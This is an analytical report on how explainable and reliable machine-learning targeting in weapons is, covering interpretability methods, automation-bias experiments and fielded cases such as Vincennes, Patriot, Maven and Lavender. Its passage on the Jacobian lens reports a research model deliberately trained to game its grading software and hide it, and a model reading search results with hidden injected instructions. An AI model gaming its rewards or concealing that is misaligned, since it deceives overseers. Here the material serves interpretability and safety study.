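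She also denied that this usually reduces accuracy. In one of her examples, a computer searched criminal records for a short list of if-then rules that predict whether someone will be arrested again. The rules used only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, yet were about as accurate as a proprietary tool that American courts use. They are a machine-learning model, because they were fitted to data, but anyone can read them. Opacity is therefore a property of only some machine-learning models.

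Rudin's example works because each input already means something to a person, as distance, course and speed do for the ship's gun. Individual pixels don't, so for images her group built ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. Its explanation might be that a bird's head resembles the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow. It recognised bird species nearly as accurately as ordinary networks. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) objected that the network measures similarity differently from people. They found that ordinary image compression could make it match parts that look nothing alike to a person, so the explanation was readable but did not make sense.

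*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier that divides an image into patches and computes each label's score as a sum of contributions from the patches. In an invented example, a raw score of 4 for "launcher" might consist of 2.6 from patches showing the vehicle and 1.4 from the trees beside it, so a developer could see that the trees matter too much. Randomising the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, changed the maps of these contributions a great deal, as it should. But the calculation inside each patch remains unreadable, so the developer might learn that the patch over the launch tube contributed 1.2 but not whether the network responded to the tube's shape or its paint.

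Readable models are therefore most useful when sensors already provide a few meaningful measurements, but in those cases engineers can also write adequate rules by hand. For camera images, readable models are easier to understand than an ordinary network but much harder to understand than the gun's three-line program.

### Looking inside a finished network

Some researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network's layers represent. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found a unit in an image classifier that responded to cars. It combined the outputs of earlier units that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows above and the wheels below. This is close to the description an engineer would want of how a weapon's network recognizes a rocket launcher. But in the next layer, the network spread its information about cars over units that mainly responded to dogs,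 so examining one unit at a time would no longer explain how it represented cars.

Much recent work concerns language models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. It finds the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, now or later, even if the model never produces them. It works in four steps:

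1. Record the list of numbers, *h*, that the model holds at some layer while it processes a text.
2. Over 1,000 sample texts, measure how small changes at that layer affect the numbers in the final layer, and average the results into a table, *J*.
3. Multiply *h* by *J* to estimate its usual effect on the final layer, then apply *W*, the model's own table for turning final-layer numbers into word scores.
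4. Sort the words by score and read the top of the list.

The readout is softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)), where "norm" rescales the numbers and softmax is the formula used to compute the classifier's confidence scores.

The team also checked whether the words shown by the lens affect the model's answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8, and the lens shows "spider" at an intermediate layer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the output changed to 6. This is stronger evidence than a map of influential pixels usually provides, because changing the supposed reason changed the answer as predicted.

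The lens also revealed faults that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit biases in the software that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 even on unrelated questions, and never appeared there for a comparison model without the fault. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the fault and counted words that fitted it. An inspector who didn't know it would have to notice the same words among many harmless ones.

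The method has other limits. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic's own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some findings on a model with public weights.

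The lens is of little use for the munition's classifier, which has three labels and no vocabulary in which to read out its intermediate steps. Even in language models, well-practised skills bypass the patterns that the lens reads. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in a model processing a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Recognising a vehicle may be more like continuing the passage than naming the language.

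The lens could be more useful if an army used a large vision-language model. When a model read search results containing hidden instructions, the lens showed the words "injection" and "fake". A similar monitor might detect the misleading signs that deceived drones in the *CHAI* experiments, but this would need testing, including against an enemy who knows about the monitor.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

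A better explanation helps only if someone acts on it sensibly. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that a human supervisor may understand a system poorly, react too slowly or defer to it. In psychology, *automation bias* means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

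For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

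People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The high end also rests on few people, since about three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.32 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The task was hard for most participants, which gave them good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5.

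In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, cadets switched their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates were roughly 8 and 18 per cent of the trials in which the advice could have misled someone.

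The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft to the civilians' 52 per cent, and people who can see the right answer are harder to mislead. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the surveys were three years apart, and the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely cause but accept that they cannot prove it.

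They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about 519 trials should have included AI advice, and the paper counts 516. This count therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting the advice.

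Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference for the civilians. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but an officer who does so depends on the honesty and quality of the test report that comes with the weapon.

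### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The cadets received advice without reasons. To find out whether reasons help, researchers have to separate two effects that they can't tell apart by measuring trust alone. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who handle alerts about cyberattacks on drones, records each person's decision before and after they see an explanation. It measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

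Suppose an operator faces 50 cases in which switching to the system's answer is correct and 50 in which keeping their own answer is correct. Without explanations, the operator switches in 30 of the first group and holds firm in 40 of the second, giving 70 correct answers out of 100. With explanations, the operator switches in 40 of the first group and holds firm in 30 of the second, so the total is still 70. The explanations have made the operator more likely to follow the system without improving the decisions, although a questionnaire might show an increase in trust that looks like an improvement.

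Experiments with civilians suggest that this happens. Kim and colleagues (2022) showed nearly 1,000 people explanations from four image-recognition methods, including GradCAM and ProtoPNet. Participants found about 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. Readable models do not necessarily solve the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model, over several experiments. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. This result weakens the case for Rudin's proposal, at least when a busy operator has to read the model.

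Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with AI help and found that explanations can also reduce overreliance when they make the answer much easier to check. An operator with a sharp picture can look at the region a map highlights and see whether it contains a launch tube. If the picture is only a dozen blurred pixels, the map gives the operator a reason to believe the machine but no way to check it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly favour designs that prompt people to verify the machine's output independently.

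### Why understanding has to come before launch

These percentages cannot be used to estimate the share of errors that a reviewer would catch in war. The participants had little time, but they were not under fire or pressure from a superior, and no one would die if they were wrong. Stress might make an operator rely too much on the machine or ignore it. The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system would probably be right far more often. Reviewers could then miss a larger share of its errors, because people check less carefully when automation is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that users make more errors from insufficient checking with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

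With an AWS, nobody reviews the image before the strike. A map of the pixels that made the munition dive could help investigators afterwards, if the munition transmitted it before impact, but it would come too late to save the people in the fire engine. Before launch, the commander has no image to explain. The commander needs to know which kinds of scene the model tends to get wrong, but most explanation methods explain only one output at a time.

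Developers therefore have to turn explanations of single images into general warnings. They could compute the patch contributions for thousands of test images and pick out those in which most of the score came from outside the vehicle. If many of these showed woodland, they could test whether woodland misleads the model by photographing other vehicles there and measuring how often the model mistook them for launchers. Developers have months to do this work and check their conclusions, whereas operators have only a few seconds.

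Jensen and colleagues describe two DARPA programmes that reflect these different needs. One aimed to make models explain themselves so that users would trust them appropriately. The other, on competence-aware machine learning, aims to build systems that recognise the conditions in which their performance changes. The second aim is better suited to the decision to launch, because a commander can act on a statement such as "unreliable in woodland" by choosing a different search area or weapon.

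If snow begins to fall over the search area after launch, an operator who knows that the model fails in snow can prevent a wrongful attack only if the munition can still receive an abort order.

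## The record of fielded systems

Laboratory experiments leave out frightened operators, worn equipment and enemies who shoot back. Armed forces seldom measure how well their targeting systems perform in war, and they publish even less. The fullest public accounts concern air-defence systems that follow written rules. These accounts provide a standard for judging systems that use machine learning.

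### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus that had taken off for Dubai seven minutes earlier, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The cruiser's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, ran on hand-written software. The captain turned the firing key himself, so Aegis was not operating as an AWS.

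The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis performed as designed. The investigators had tapes of the radar tracks and of every button the operators pressed. Aegis accurately tracked the airliner while the plane climbed inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. Nobody had advertised the system as able to recognise types of aircraft.

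The interface had two weaknesses. The first involved identification friend or foe (IFF), which warships use as one way to identify aircraft by sending a radio query and reading the code sent back. Operators had to move the area covered by the IFF device by hand. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track moved towards the ship, but the device still covered the area near the airport. It briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The second weakness was that the large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude, so somebody had to read it from a console.

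In the last minute before the launch, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also considered it possible that he had read out distances and his listeners mistook them for altitudes. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Training and organisation also contributed. The captain had rearranged the watch for operations in the Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a second check.

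Senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the issue, because an unidentified aircraft was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings, and the captain had very little time. The inquiry was also an American investigation of an American ship, conducted without the airliner's flight recorder, and the published version has many deletions.

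Investigators could examine how the IFF device worked, so they could explain how it might have attached the wrong code to the airliner and suggest specific fixes, such as making the device follow the selected track. But this did not help the crew, who would have needed to know about the weakness before the aircraft appeared.

### Two Patriot losses in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard.

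The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the written rule Patriot used to recognise hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software applied the criteria correctly, so the fault was in the specification, as in the earlier example of the ship's gun and the friendly jet.

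The Tornado's IFF equipment did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working largely apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The crew had about a minute to decide and were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

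*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command instead blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, but five of the eight factors in the British inquiry concerned how the Americans had programmed or operated Patriot, or trained its crews.

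After this loss, commanders left Patriot's software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a person had to make a launcher ready before it could fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

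Nobody in this case had decided to fire. Interference caused the false track, but the interface treated an order to prepare as an order to attack, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten under pressure. Patriot was operating as an AWS, although the officer thought a human would still have to decide before it fired.

Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, calls its hand-written logic "brittle". A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The army used this logic at lower altitudes, where far more objects could be confused with missiles. A change of setting therefore caused trouble even though the software had not been trained on data. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he had reason to see the losses as proving him right.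 But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

According to the Board, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. Yet there was only about one mistake for every 20,000 sorties. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare, as with the tank detector described earlier.

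The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less optimistic, because people are poor at staying vigilant while supervising an automated system. In his experience, officials have been willing to say a system is under human control when this means little more than somebody sitting at the console.

### Learned models in military trials

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known failure of a learned targeting model in spoken remarks, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The failure occurred in a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. When it then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene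 from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers, not what its operators believed. Military Times describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test. He did not say how many images were used or how the program scored with the first sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once. The result is plausible, since the accuracy of Shaya's radar networks fell to 26 per cent when the viewing angle changed by 45 degrees, but nobody outside the Air Force can check it.

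Project Maven is better documented. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) calls it arguably the American military's most significant AI project to date. The project began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for people, vehicles and buildings. It now includes the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence to help staff find targets. Commanders decide whether to attack, so Maven is a decision-support system.

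Published figures for Project Maven's accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report of about 80 per cent, one week into combat trials. In 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on the project, the success rate of some models fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

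The comparison between Afghanistan and the Philippines is the most useful of these because it concerns the same models in two settings. It is consistent with laboratory evidence that networks rely on backgrounds. But the figures come from a journalist's book, as reported in a review, without sample sizes or a definition of success. The review also mentions trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, but gives no figures for either. People also cite a figure of under 30 per cent in snow, usually crediting Manson's Bloomberg article.

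No one has published scores for these analysts in snow or jungle, so their 84 per cent does not show that people cope better with new conditions. A success rate also does not measure how often Maven marked a harmless object as a target.

A third story, about deception, appears in Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* and is based on the recollections of Phil Root, an official at DARPA. For six days, engineers trained a robot's detection software on a group of Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, they placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from 300 metres away. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up dressed as a fir tree.

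Unlike the attackers in most laboratory experiments, the Marines had no access to the model's weights. They only had to guess that it had learned what walking people look like, so the story is evidence of brittleness as well as of vulnerability to deception. But it is one official's recollection of one exercise, and nobody tested another detector for comparison. An alarm triggered by any nearby movement might have detected all eight Marines, but it would also have reacted to dogs and passing cars.

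### The Kargu-2 in Libya

News reports have often described the Turkish Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. The claim goes back to a March 2021 report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel wrote that remotely operated combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had pursued retreating troops in 2020, without specifying which. It added that these autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

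Photographs of wreckage supported the panel's finding that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya in breach of the embargo. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had selected its own target there, and it attributed no particular death to one. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine learning and autonomous operation, but after the report its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Investigators can identify a munition's computer from its wreckage, but usually not the mode the operator had chosen. The Libyan case therefore provides no evidence of how accurate the Kargu-2's software was, or how easily an enemy could deceive it.

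### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the software had learned from data about known militants and scored people from 1 to 100, using clues such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

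The officers said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred people and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. However, the number marked depended on the threshold the army set, and the error rate could have changed with it. The result also depended on who counted as a militant. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

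Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. Such a check would catch almost none of the errors that matter, because a male police officer or relative with communication habits similar to a militant's would pass it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, this is the most serious reported example of people relying on an opaque model's output. But no one has published the model, the sample or the approvals, so outsiders cannot measure how often Lavender's errors led to an attack.

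### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jammers cut the radio link to many drones before the drones reach their targets. Developers on both sides have therefore added machine vision to guide the drone over the last few hundred metres. Usually, an operator marks a vehicle on the video screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after the operator loses the video feed. A person has selected the target, so a drone used this way is not acting as an AWS.

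In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. No published strike records support these ranges. Even if they are right, they mainly concern drones that would otherwise have lost contact with their operators. They do not measure how well the software distinguishes a tank from a tractor, since the operator has already identified the target.

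Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. One of them, Aero Center, said this was meant to protect civilians. The companies were describing their own products, and they described how people use the drones, not what the software could do with a different setting. The Geneva description of LAWS is based on what a system can do.

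In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, and published details of a commercial AI computer taken from the wreckage. The computer is powerful enough to run a vision model, which makes the claim credible but does not show how the V2U chose its targets in any particular attack. The agency also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

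Armies also appear to be trying to deceive machine vision. From 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it harder for computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. This is an American explanation of a Russian measure, and others had suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the wings from small drones. Some missile seekers compare the scene with a stored image instead of using a learned model, and the tyres could be meant to confuse those. There is no publicly known case of the tyres making a weapon miss.

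There is better evidence that decoys deceive people. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after drone operators mistook them for real ones. The officials had reason to exaggerate, but the example illustrates that human review does not make a weapon safe from decoys.

### AI-supported targeting in Iran

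It is even harder to tell what AI contributed to the American strikes on Iran in 2026. In early March, a commentator told Fortune (2026) that he thought the speed and volume of the strikes were "AI-enabled", but he was inferring this from the pace of the campaign. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the strikes hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days.

One strike hit a school in Minab, and US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The Decoder, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and links the failure to ageing target databases. On this account, the error did not depend on a learned model's judgement. As with the altitude of Flight 655, the correct information existed but did not reach the people who made the decision. Some targeting experts quoted in the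 same report hope that more AI would help, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

AI could still make such errors more likely by leaving less time to check. According to Manson, as summarised by GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. If 50 people shared the work around the clock, this increase would cut the time available for each target from 72 minutes to about 14. The figure of 50 is hypothetical, and processing a target does not always lead to an attack, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson says that their ability to verify the information is eroding.

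### The cases compared

| Case | Acting as an AWS? | Learned model? | What the evidence bears on | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No | No | Interface and human error | Official inquiry with data tapes |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No, the crew launched | No | Brittleness | Summary of British inquiry |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, unintentionally | No | Brittleness; opacity to the operator | Account by an army psychologist |
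| Air Force classifier | No, a trial | Yes | Brittleness | One general's remarks |
| Maven | No, decision support | Yes | Brittleness | Journalism and a book |
| Marines and the robot | No, a trial | Yes | Deception; brittleness | One official's recollection |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Not established | Advertised by the maker | None of the three | UN panel's report |
| Lavender in Gaza | No, decision support | Yes, according to officers | Opacity | Unnamed officers; the army disputes it |
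| Vision-guided drones in Ukraine | Usually not | Often | None of the three | Makers and officials |
| Russian V2U | Claimed | Claimed | None of the three | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Depends on the weapon | Unclear | Deception | An American official's explanation |
| Strikes on Iran, 2026 | Not established | Yes, in part | Human review | Press reports |

### Why the record is biased

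The best-documented failures in the table involve systems that follow written rules. These systems have been in service for longer, and governments tend to investigate thoroughly when the victims are airline passengers or allied troops, so the table does not show that rule-based systems fail more often. *Meaning-less Human Control*, an academic study of air-defence operators, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. The Vincennes and Patriot crews survived and could testify. A munition that strikes a farm lorry behind enemy lines after mistaking it for a launcher destroys its own computer, and investigators may never reach the site.

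Much of the rest of the record is secret. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Maven Smart System came about, leaves out details of the system because the military still uses it. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report and kept the full version classified. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast about the war in Iran, Bateman and Manson (2026) ask which military decisions are being automated and how well AI performs on the battlefield. The podcast's introduction describes key details as largely hidden.

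The people who disclose information often want to sell a weapon or discredit an enemy. A manufacturer may advertise autonomy to customers and then emphasise human control once critics object, as STM did. Armed forces also choose which strike videos to release. If a unit launches 100 drones, hits with 45 and publishes videos of the 20 clearest hits, viewers cannot tell that more than half of the drones missed.

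Patriot is the only case here with a reasonably complete count of both engagements and mistakes, and even there the Defense Science Board found that the data were often too limited to determine the exact causes. For most newer weapons, Anews notes, public information does not always show how far people were involved in an individual attack. When a drone hits a civilian lorry, its model may have misclassified the lorry, an enemy may have deceived the model, jamming may have pushed the drone off course, or an operator may have chosen the wrong vehicle. The wreckage could look the same in all four cases. To identify the cause, investigators would need the images, model scores and operator commands from the seconds before impact, much as the Vincennes inquiry needed the ship's tapes.
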